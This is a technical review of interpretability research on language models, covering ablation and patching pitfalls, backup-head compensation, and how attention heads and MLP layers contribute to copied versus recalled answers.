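Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model itself. They added a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head, which can shut the connection off completely. They then trained the model to keep as few gates open as possible without losing much accuracy:

$$\min \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{prediction loss} \le \tau$$

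Here $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a limit close to the original model's loss. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B 0.44%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

The researchers then built transcoder graphs for GPT-2 and asked which heads carried each edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", an edge ran directly from features for "large" to the output "small". In the retrained model, five key-query pairs in late layers (each linking two particular tokens in one head) carried 80% of this edge. In the original model, reaching 80% took more than forty heads. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the original.

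With so few pairs, the researchers could trace what directed the attention. The queries depended mainly on features for bracketed text at the last token, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large". The researchers consider this consistent with the French example. But the "opposite" features that Kamath and colleagues suppressed were on the query side, so the two models may direct their attention somewhat differently.

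In this case, late heads convert "large" into "small" and write the result almost directly to the output. In the MLP account, late MLP layers do this. However, GPT-2 is very small, and the retraining favored changes in how it uses attention. The original model might rely on a different mix of heads and MLP layers. The retrained model is easier to explain, but the explanation applies to the original only if the two work in the same way.

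### Features that direct attention

A feature on one token can affect the answer by attracting a head's attention, even if it does nothing to raise the answer's logit. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features suited to this role using only the weights of the models and their autoencoders. For every feature in one layer, they calculated how strongly each head in the next layer would attend from it to every other feature.

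A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention would go to ten other features. A feature is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most would direct an average of more than 25% of their attention to it. The table gives the average share of features that met each definition.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
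| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. They also depend on the autoencoder, because each feature competes for attention with all the others, and Llama's autoencoder has twice as many features as Gemma-2-9B's. On a real prompt, perhaps a few hundred features would be active.

The ablations are more convincing. Liu and Deng removed one feature at a time on a prompt that strongly activated it, then measured the change in attention in the next layer. For comparison, they removed a feature of similar strength that was active on the same token but met neither definition. In the 18 tests of query specialists, the median ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161. For key hubs, it ranged from 9 to 37.

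The effects can be small even when the ratios are large. Removing a key hub typically changed the average attention from later tokens by around 0.001, although averaging over dozens of tokens may hide a large change at one of them. Liu and Deng measured these effects only on attention in the next layer, so their results don't show that the changes would alter a model's answer. The "correct answer" features are better evidence of an effect on the answer, because changing them only on the key side shifted it.

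The features that direct attention overlap with those that promote words. In the Gemma models, the overlap was large, although features that promote a coherent set of tokens tended to play a smaller role in attention. In Llama's early layers, features that recognize particular input tokens could play a larger role in attention than other features. A feature labeled "say B" might therefore also affect where a later head attends, and measuring its direct effect on the logits would miss this.

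### Which component made the choice?

Once researchers describe heads in terms of features, a "say B" feature is no longer evidence for the MLP account by itself, because a head could have written it. A head can also produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, as the antonym examples show. The two accounts still differ on which component determined the choice, and a list of features isn't enough to tell which account is right.

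In the World War II question, supporters of both accounts could agree that heads attend to option B because of the "correct answer" features and copy its letter, which a late MLP layer then amplifies. They could still disagree about how much of the logit difference depends on the amplification.

The interventions that Kamath and colleagues ran don't settle this, because they let the later MLP layers respond, as the persuasion experiments did.

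A multitoken transcoder can make it harder to tell how much attention heads and MLP layers each contributed to a choice. Jermyn and colleagues note that one of its features can both move information and transform it, combining what a head and an MLP layer do in the original model. That may make a circuit easier to read, but a researcher would have to go back to the original heads and MLP layers to measure their separate contributions.

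## How ablations and feature labels can point to the wrong component

A component doesn't necessarily make a choice just because removing it changes the answer or its activation predicts the answer, though researchers often credit it on those grounds. The component can be necessary for another reason, for instance because it carries information about which options the prompt listed, and its activation can predict a choice that other components made. Researchers can also wrongly rule out the component that normally makes the choice, because the model can still give the same answer without it.

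### Later components can compensate

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's original top answer. Most layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The total effect should be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

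Later layers were compensating for the removed layer. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to an answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. For layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

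A toy model from the same paper shows why this makes ablation hard to interpret:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Here $x$ is a component's contribution, which normally equals $u$, and $f$ is what later components add. If $f = -x$, later components always cancel the contribution and $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ when $x = 0$, a backup replaces the missing contribution and $y$ is always $u$. Removing the component doesn't change $y$ in either case, even though in the second case the component normally supplies all of $y$.

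Compensation can therefore hide a head that copies the answer. It can also make a late MLP layer seem to promote an answer when the layer is only opposing it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is ablated. The compensation was usually partial, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final normalization step, and part from a small number of MLP neurons.

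It's hard to tell from a complete removal whether a backup switched on or a component had been opposing the answer all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the signal gradually instead. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the two answers. (This is good evidence that MLP layers matter in true-or-false choices, though it doesn't show which heads supplied the neurons' input.)

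They then set these neurons to values on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, -1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For each later unit $r$, they measured how much it supported the correct answer, and found a roughly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is -1. The unit contributes -1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral and +1 when the signal is reversed. It follows the same rule in all three cases, but a researcher who saw only the first and last values might think it had switched on as a backup.

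Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at 1, 0 and -1 also predicted those at the half steps, with a median error of 9% of a unit's range. Much of what looks like repair may therefore be opposition that was there from the start. But the study covers only one task, and the researchers chose units whose outputs favored or suppressed words related to truth, so the share of opposing units may not be typical.

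Some heads do look like backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 that attends to the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John but normally adds only 0.07 to that name's lead. It added 0.21 after the researchers removed the main name-copying heads. The straight-line rule may cover this head too, because a unit with a negative slope can still make a positive contribution. In the same GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

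Removing a head may trigger its backup heads indirectly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that backup heads in Pythia-410M contributed more as researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one. But when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads barely responded.

A researcher can guard against compensation by removing suspected backups together with the main head, or by holding later components at their original values. When Kamath and colleagues froze the other heads' attention patterns in the "Aunt Sally" example, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads. The researchers suspect that later heads compensate for the steering when their attention patterns aren't frozen. If so, the 3–10% of heads originally steered is more than the model uses when nobody intervenes.

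### Replacing a component with zero or with its average

An ablation replaces a component's output, and the conclusion can depend on the replacement. In 2026, an independent researcher looked for the attention head that drives a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words. Setting the output of one head in the same layer to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, so the head looked like its main source. Setting the head's output to its average instead raised the activation by 7%. The two results support opposite conclusions about the head, though they come from one run on one layer and may not hold elsewhere.

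*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that a head's output is an average plus a part that varies between prompts. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Suppose a head adds between 0.9 and 1.1 to a feature's activation on every prompt. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the activation by about 1, but setting it to its average changes the activation by at most 0.1. The head gives the feature a constant boost and has little to do with which prompts activate it. A constant boost can't explain why a model picks A on one prompt and B on another.

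Zero ablation and mean ablation often agree. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's score on grade-school math problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. Agreement seems most likely when a model's average activations are close to zero. In five such models, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the effects of the two methods. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero.

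The choice of replacement can matter much more when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the researchers set the other components to zero, but in 3% when they replaced them with outputs from other inputs. The prediction survives more often with zero partly because zero also removes the components that push against the answer. When the researchers removed the important components instead, the choice of replacement changed the result by at most seven points.

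Mean ablation isn't always the better test. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating either of two groups of heads lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50, so the test didn't distinguish between the groups.

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows why setting a component to zero can be a poor way to study a choice. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 5. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -5$, which is five times as far from neutral as the false statement's value. On the false statement, it gives $\lambda = +5$, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. For a choice between two options, it is safer to replace the component's activation with its value from a matching prompt that has the other answer, and to try several strengths.

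### Features that predict a choice without controlling it

A feature can predict a model's answer very well and still have almost no influence on it. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a prompt makes a false claim about a country's customs, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, when the documented custom is to wait. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that predict whether the model will resist the claim.

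In Qwen-3.5-27B, a single feature at layer 34 had an AUROC of .83, meaning it ranks a random answer that resists above a random one that doesn't about 83% of the time. But when the researchers switched this feature on while the model wrote 200 answers, the share that resisted rose only from 46.2% to 49.5%. The gain over switching on a random feature was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. Tripling the feature's strength didn't raise the rate further, and switching the feature off didn't change the rate. The edits did affect the output, changing the wording of at least 83% of the answers.

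Erasing the false claim had a much larger effect. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the claim's tokens with an average from the rest of the scenario. Doing this before layer 24 raised resistance by 29.5 points, from 47.0% to 76.5%, while doing it after layer 36 raised resistance by only 7.5 points. This is a bigger intervention than changing one feature, so the two effects aren't directly comparable. But it shows that resistance could change a lot, and that the model had taken in most of the claim's influence by about the depth where the predictive feature appears.

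Arif and colleagues conclude that many directions carry the response by that point and that the feature only reflects it. Suppose ten directions each add 0.3 to a logit difference and always rise and fall together. Any one of them predicts the answer as well as all ten, but removing one leaves 90% of the effect. A feature might also predict the answer without contributing to it, because it responds to the same information as the directions that do contribute.

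A researcher who finds a feature that predicts the model's answers should change it and count how many answers switch, then do the same with a random feature from the same layer for comparison. This test also applies to a feature that seems to encode a policy conclusion, such as "this action is not allowed". A feature that fails the test may still be useful for monitoring.

### Features that respond to particular words

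A feature may also respond to words that often accompany a decision rather than to the decision itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for supposed reasoning features, which are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. In each setup, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. This alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the setup, though in some cases only slightly.

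The researchers tested 248 of the remaining features by having a language model search for counterexamples. The model wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning text to keep the meaning but leave the feature almost inactive. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. That definition is strict, and a group of features might still track reasoning even if no single feature does.

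Sparse autoencoders may represent recurring words like "wait" more readily than reasoning because training pushes them to use few features. One feature can represent such a word, but reasoning takes many forms and may need many features.

A "correct answer" feature could also be responding to another cue, such as an option being longer or more precise than the others. A researcher could check by rewording the correct option and by adding the suspected cue to a wrong one.

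A feature's label is easier to verify when the feature responds to only one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted such features and measured the logit of the matching word. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder, the logit fell significantly more than when they deleted comparable features. In one set of results for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Deletions in early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

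Deleting a late "say B" feature would probably lower B's score regardless of what led the model to B. That result would support the label, but it wouldn't show that the feature selected B over A.

The choice of autoencoder also affects how necessary a feature appears. After deleting each feature, Cho and colleagues used the same layer to measure the word's rank among all possible outputs. In Gemma-3-1B, the rank stayed within about twice its original value for 91% of features from one family of autoencoders, but for only 68% from another. In two Llama-based models with a third family, the figure was 96–98%. Both Gemma results come from the same model, so a feature can look replaceable or essential partly because of how researchers trained the autoencoder. Repeating the test with a second autoencoder is a sensible precaution.

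### When a patch carries the whole answer

Activation patching can mislead researchers when it transfers more information than they intend. Near the end of the model, the residual stream at the last position already contains the answer, so patching all of it will usually make the model produce the other prompt's answer, as it did in Variengien and Winsor's experiments. Researchers can't tell from such a result which component chose the answer.

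A patch to a single head can have a similar problem. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied a head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to carry the instruction to add or subtract times. It was the leading head in a group of five whose removal damaged answers to time questions far more than answers to other questions. Its output contained readable information about the task. After the head was removed, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

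Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, copying the output raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338. The control had no change of operation to transfer, so the head must have carried something more general about the source prompt, even though the first result looked like a transfer of the instruction to add.

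None of the eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the earlier tests transferred a specific computation, but this doesn't prove that they lack one. Quirke's method did work on a vague prompt, where adding a known task direction raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction couldn't override an explicit instruction, so the method may miss some real effects.

For multiple-choice questions, a suitable control is a target prompt with the option labels swapped. If a patch carries the letter already chosen in the source prompt, it should still make the model more likely to answer with that letter, even though the letter now labels a different option.

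Another control target could have no options, such as "The letter after W is". If the source prompt's answer was (Y), a signal that carries the finished answer should raise Y over X there, but a signal that only selects among options should have little effect. A rise in Y would be compatible with the attention account, in which a copying head delivers the letter, but it would show only that the letter was delivered, not how the model chose it.

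### The minimum evidence for naming a component

Quirke argues that researchers should treat necessity, readable information, repair and transfer as separate claims. Even all four together don't establish that a component made a choice, because it could be passing on a choice made earlier. To say that a component chose B over A, a researcher should show at least that:

1. Replacing its output with its output from a matching prompt with the other answer usually switches the choice, far more often than the same replacement does for random components in the same layers.
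2. The switch doesn't depend on an unusual replacement value or on how backups respond. If it requires a later MLP layer to respond, the explanation should include that layer.
3. On a control target with different labels or a different order, the answer changes in the way that the component's supposed role predicts.
4. No earlier component passes the same tests by acting through this one.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. In the World War II question, the heads that attend to option B might meet the first three, but whatever activates the "correct answer" features would be a better candidate for the component that made the choice. If several components contribute to the choice, describing their sequence is more accurate than naming one of them.

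## Answers copied from the prompt and answers recalled from training

When the answer to a question is in the prompt, a model can copy it. Otherwise, the model has to recall the answer from training, using information stored in its weights. If attention heads did all the copying and MLP layers did all the recall, researchers could decide between the two accounts by checking whether the prompt contains the answer.

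The division between copied and recalled answers doesn't match the division between attention heads and late MLP features. Attention heads transfer recalled answers as well as copied ones. The MLP layers that seem to supply facts act mostly on earlier tokens, and they come before the late layers where the MLP account places the choice.

### Where models seem to store facts

People associate MLP layers with recall largely because of research on editing facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues traced a GPT model's factual answers to its middle MLP layers, and they could change a fact by editing the weights of just one of them. If such an edit makes a model name a different city, it's natural to conclude that MLP layers recall the city.

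A 2023 study by Geva, Bastings and colleagues attributed recall to both MLP and attention layers. According to *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the study found that early MLP layers enrich the subject's tokens with related attributes, and late attention layers then select the correct attribute and write it to the last position.

Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is", MLP layers at "Poland" would add information about Warsaw, and a later head at "is" would attend to "Poland" and bring that information to the last position. The head would do almost the same thing as in copying, except that the word it delivers isn't in the prompt. Patching the late MLP layers at the last position might have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that MLP layers don't matter for recall.

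*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal evidence that MLP layers contribute to recall. When the researchers canceled the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens, the correct answer's logit fell. But this removes everything those layers write at those tokens, so it shows that the layers matter for recall but not that they store the fact.

### Setting the prompt against the model's memory

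To compare copying with recall, researchers write prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training and then ask for that fact. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) does this with world capitals. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital is. The model answers "London" if it copies from the prompt and "Warsaw" if it recalls the fact from training.

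In Pythia-1.4b, the researchers measured each head's direct effect on the logits of the city in the prompt and the true capital. Some heads favored the first city and others the second. The researchers then scaled individual heads up or down and tested the model on 62,992 prompts.

Without any changes, the model named the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the true capital 43% of the time. The largest shift came from changing a layer-15 head that favored the true capital, which the researchers call a memory head. When they multiplied its output by a negative number, the model named the city in the prompt 86.2% of the time (88% in the paper's abstract) and the true capital 4% of the time.

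So a single head can strongly influence whether a model gives a recalled answer. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's effect instead of just removing it. Suppose the head normally adds 1 to Warsaw's lead over London. Multiplying its output by -0.7, the setting that worked best on the tuning examples, makes it subtract 0.7 instead. The 86.2% therefore overstates how much the model normally depends on this head.

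Making the model use its memory was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers that named the true capital only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLP layers hold much of what the model learned in training, but they didn't test this.

The memory head also seems to specialize in geography. Its weights mostly promote geographical words, and the same scaling didn't work on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of facts. There, the model gave fewer true answers and fewer answers from the prompt.

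Ortu and colleagues used CounterFact to build prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 favored the false answer over the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Attention layers contributed more to the false answer's lead than MLP layers did. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this result, with peak contributions of about 1.3 for an attention layer and 0.7 for an MLP layer. These figures measure direct effects at the last position, so they leave out whatever MLP layers did earlier at "iPhone".

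A few heads made the true answer, "Apple", more likely, mainly by attending to the false answer, "Google", and lowering its logit. They did little to raise the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues increased two of these heads' attention to the false answer, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

### Suppressing a copy is different from recalling a fact

These heads might suppress "Google" because they detect that it's wrong. Or they might be copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word the model is about to repeat, whether or not it's correct. McDougall and colleagues had already described one of the two GPT-2 heads as a copy suppression head.

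Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by replacing the false statement with a true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppress only falsehoods, strengthening them should not make the true answer less likely here. But when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to "Apple" by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70%, and its wrong answers were mostly words like "the" or "also". This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general, whether the copied statement is true or false.

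If the heads only suppress copying, it's less clear where the true answers come from. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". With the heads' attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time on these prompts. On the rest, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time, and 45% of its answers were neither the true one nor the false one. Many answers that look recalled may therefore be copied from a different word in the prompt.

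This also makes one piece of evidence for MLP fact storage harder to interpret. Ortu and colleagues found that GPT-2's first MLP layer roughly doubled the true answer's logit at the subject's tokens, from 0.9 to 1.93. If the subject is "Honda Aviator", the increase may have little to do with stored knowledge about who makes it, because the name already contains the answer.

Dotsinski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 then gave 2,158 true answers and 2,171 false ones, so avoiding the repeated sentence was enough to make copying much less common. Strengthening the two heads cut the false answers to 175 but raised the true ones only to 2,751. The increase in true answers was about 30% of the decrease in false ones, and the rest of the decrease was matched by more answers that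 were neither.

The heads' influence also varies between models and topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer, or switching off the main copying head, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either more heads are involved or the method for finding them doesn't suit this model. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that supported the false answer on questions about places and the true answer on questions about languages. Its average effect was only 0.03, so ranking heads by average effect would have missed it.

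### Heads that deliver recalled answers

Other heads seem to deliver facts from training. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for them in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how much each head contributed when the model repeated a false answer from a passage and when it answered correctly from memory, without a passage. They called the 100 heads that contributed most to the first task relative to the second "in-context heads", and the 100 at the opposite end "parametric heads".

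Removing 20 in-context heads from Llama 3.1 reduced its accuracy when it had a passage, and removing 20 parametric heads reduced its accuracy when it had none. The losses ranged from 14% to 64%, depending on the setting. Removing parametric heads had little effect on answers from a passage, but removing in-context heads also hurt answers from memory, probably because some of these heads process the question. The label "in-context" therefore covers both interpreting the question and copying an answer.

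In another test, the researchers recorded the outputs of 50 parametric heads while Llama completed a statement about one person, such as where that person was born. They then added these outputs while Llama processed a question about someone else. The model gave the first person's details 39% of the time, compared with 7% when the outputs came from random heads.

This shows that the heads carry facts that aren't in the second prompt, but not that the heads' own weights store those facts. Earlier MLP layers may already have added the fact to the vectors that the heads read. Kahardipraja and colleagues do not establish how the heads work with MLP layers. One test would be to replace the MLP outputs at the person's name with those for a different person and check whether the heads still carry the original fact.

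A recalled answer may also come from several contributions added together. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda describe heads that add contributions from different source tokens. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", for example, the contribution from "Colosseum" might favor both Rome and Italy, while the one from "country" favors countries in general. Neither alone would single out Italy, but their sum would. This process differs from copying, even though heads carry it out.

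### Pushing a model from copying to recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between copying and recall by adding a single vector to the residual stream. To find the vector, they placed the same false answer in two kinds of context. A relevant context made a false claim about the subject, such as that Elkhorn Ridge (which is in Antarctica) is located in the continent of Dublin. An irrelevant one only mentioned the false answer, for instance in a sentence about gardening in Dublin. They averaged the residual stream over each kind of context and took the difference:

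$$v = \bar{r}_{\text{irrelevant}} - \bar{r}_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad r \to r + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat the context as irrelevant and recall the true answer, while a negative $\alpha$ should make it copy the false answer from the context. The table compares the two directions. The success rates are the highest across layers on one question set, PopQA, with the question placed before the context.

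| | Towards recall | Towards copying |
|---|---|---|
| Strength ($\alpha$) | +30 | -3 |
| Tokens where it works | The false answer only | The false answer, the subject or the last token |
| Effect on fluency | Sharp deterioration | Little change |
| Success in Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| Success in OLMo-2 1B | 25% | 15% |

The researchers conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Copying did take less force to induce, but attempts to induce recall succeeded more often. The prompts also differed, with the recall test starting from contexts that asserted the false answer and the copying test from vague ones that only mentioned it.

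The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may explain some of the asymmetry. They told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one and otherwise to use their own knowledge, so copying was already the default. The vector may also only partly control whether a model copies or recalls. An $\alpha$ of 1, which corresponds to the average difference between the two kinds of context, was too weak to change the answers, and an $\alpha$ of 30 goes far beyond anything the contexts themselves produce.

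In Gemma, successful steering towards recall reduced later layers' attention to the false answer and increased their attention to the subject. The true answer then overtook the false one. MLP layers' support for the true answer rose only slightly, and the evidence for that rise was statistically weak. This suggests that the choice may depend largely on which token the heads attend to, since they would copy the false answer if they attended to it but recall a fact if they attended to the subject. However, Farahani and colleagues only observed these changes in attention. They would have to patch the attention patterns alone to show that the changes caused the switch.

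### Copying words and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two sets of attention heads that copy in different ways. Token induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens, such as "waxwing", and copy the meaning of the whole word.

To separate the roles of token and concept induction heads, the researchers ablated each set while models copied or translated lists of words. In Llama-2-7b, removing token induction heads ruined the model's ability to copy random tokens but left its ability to copy English words intact. Removing concept induction heads hurt translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but not verbatim copying. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9b, the effects of removing token induction heads were less clear.

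After researchers removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b, it began to paraphrase sentences it was meant to repeat, changing some of the words and their order. In another experiment, they moved the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, and the model gave the Chinese word for "child". The concept heads carried the meaning, and other parts of the model had to turn it into a Chinese word.

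Nonsense tokens make a good test for verbatim copying because a random sequence has no meaning for the concept heads to carry and the model can't have memorized it in training, so it has to copy the tokens themselves. Made-up labels like "foo" and "bar" work for a similar reason, though the model may still have associations with them. Success with nonsense shows that a model can copy verbatim, but not how much it relies on this ability for ordinary words, since English copying still worked after either set of heads was removed.

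*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same distinction with names. The study gave Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, prompts that introduced someone by name and then asked for the name. The last position could draw on the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers, but often did when the window was in the second half, with the best results around layer 20 and near the end.

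The researchers then blocked the words around the name from attending to it, but still let the last position attend to it directly. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien".

In two of the five prompt templates, the model often gave the wrong person or no name at all. In late layers, the last position was attending less to the name than normal. When the researchers restored that attention, almost all answers again referred to the right person.

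The surrounding words seem to help later layers find the name and reproduce its exact form. They mostly didn't store the name, because almost every answer was wrong when the last position could attend to them but not to the name. Letting them attend to the name in only layers 5 and 6 produced much of the improvement in these two templates.

The model's mistaken answer, "George", isn't in the prompt. The task required only copying, yet the model combined a name from the prompt with something it had learned in training. Because He and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, "Attention layers alone" in their title means that only some layers could attend to the name, not that the model copied it without MLP layers.

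### When irrelevant text weakens a recalled answer

Copying heads can also be active when the prompt contains nothing useful to copy. Kukreja and colleagues tested five models by putting unrelated sentences before factual questions. In their running example, adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Adding the false statement that the capital is Munich instead lowered it by 2.6.

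Some heads copied words from the unrelated sentence to the last position. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the value a head read at one word while keeping its attention pattern fixed, and the head's output shifted towards the replacement word. Unlike copying by a standard induction head, this copying didn't require an earlier matching phrase, although a match made it stronger.

The researchers examined heads that attended to the unrelated sentence and gave "Berlin" less support than usual. They split each head's output into a part $P$ from the unrelated sentence and a part $U$ from everything else. "Berlin" lost support because $U$ was weaker. $P$ raised the scores of words related to the unrelated sentence but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin", so copying "Computers" does not explain the loss.

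This can happen because a head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head normally gives all its weight to "Germany" and adds 1 to the logit of "Berlin". If half of the weight moves to "Computers", the head adds only 0.5 to "Berlin", even though nothing it reads from "Computers" counts against "Berlin". Blocking the head's attention to the unrelated sentence returns the weight to the other tokens. If $a$ is the share of attention that the sentence had taken, and the head's inputs stay the same, the output becomes

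$$a_{\text{blocked}} = \frac{U}{1-a}$$

where $a_{\text{blocked}}$ is the head's output after the block. With $a = 0.5$, this doubles $U$ and restores the full contribution of 1 to "Berlin".

The researchers blocked about ten attention heads in each of four models during arithmetic and reading tasks that included distracting text. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the distracting text. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 31%, because the larger set included heads that also attend to useful context.

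The unrelated sentence barely changed the MLP layers' measured contribution at the subject. The model still had the information about Germany at "Germany", but some heads passed on less of it. Kukreja and colleagues measured only certain attributes at the subject, so they could have missed some changes. Still, a researcher who assumed that recall happens only in MLP layers would look for this failure in the wrong place.

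### Which mappings hold

Copying an answer from the prompt requires attention, but attention heads don't always produce the answer by themselves. In Gao and Gao's experiments, part of the copying heads' effect in Qwen passed through late MLP layers.

Recall probably requires MLP layers, but the best evidence places their contribution at the subject's tokens in early and middle layers, with attention heads then transferring the result. This gives little support to the MLP account, in which late MLP layers write the choice.

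It is less reliable to infer where an answer came from by looking at which component favors it. A head that favors the correct answer may be copying it, delivering a recalled fact, or suppressing a competing word. A late MLP layer that favors an answer may be recalling it or turning information from the prompt into a word, as in the experiment on naming shapes in several languages.

The source of an answer and the component that writes it need separate tests. A researcher can find the source by patching the values that heads read at the subject and at the false answer. The researcher can then repeat those patches with the outputs of the late MLP layers held fixed, to test whether those layers help write the answer. The experiments that scaled heads or their attention on false statements didn't include this second step.

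## Whether a wrong answer comes from a late reversal or from redirected attention

A model may answer a question correctly, then get it wrong when the user adds a sentence to the prompt. The error could be a late reversal (the MLP account), in which attention heads still select the right option but a late MLP layer pushes the model to another one. Or the added sentence could redirect the heads to the wrong option, which later layers then pass on (the attention account).

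Suppose the heads give the right option a lead of 4 on the original prompt and the late MLP layers add nothing. After the user adds the sentence, the lead falls to -4. In a late reversal, the heads still contribute 4 and the MLP layers now contribute -8. With redirected attention, the heads contribute -4 and the MLP layers still add nothing. The table shows the right option's lead after a researcher restores part of the original computation.

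| Explanation | Nothing restored | Original attention restored | Original late MLP outputs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reversal | -4 | -4 | 4 |
| Redirected attention | -4 | 4 | -4 |

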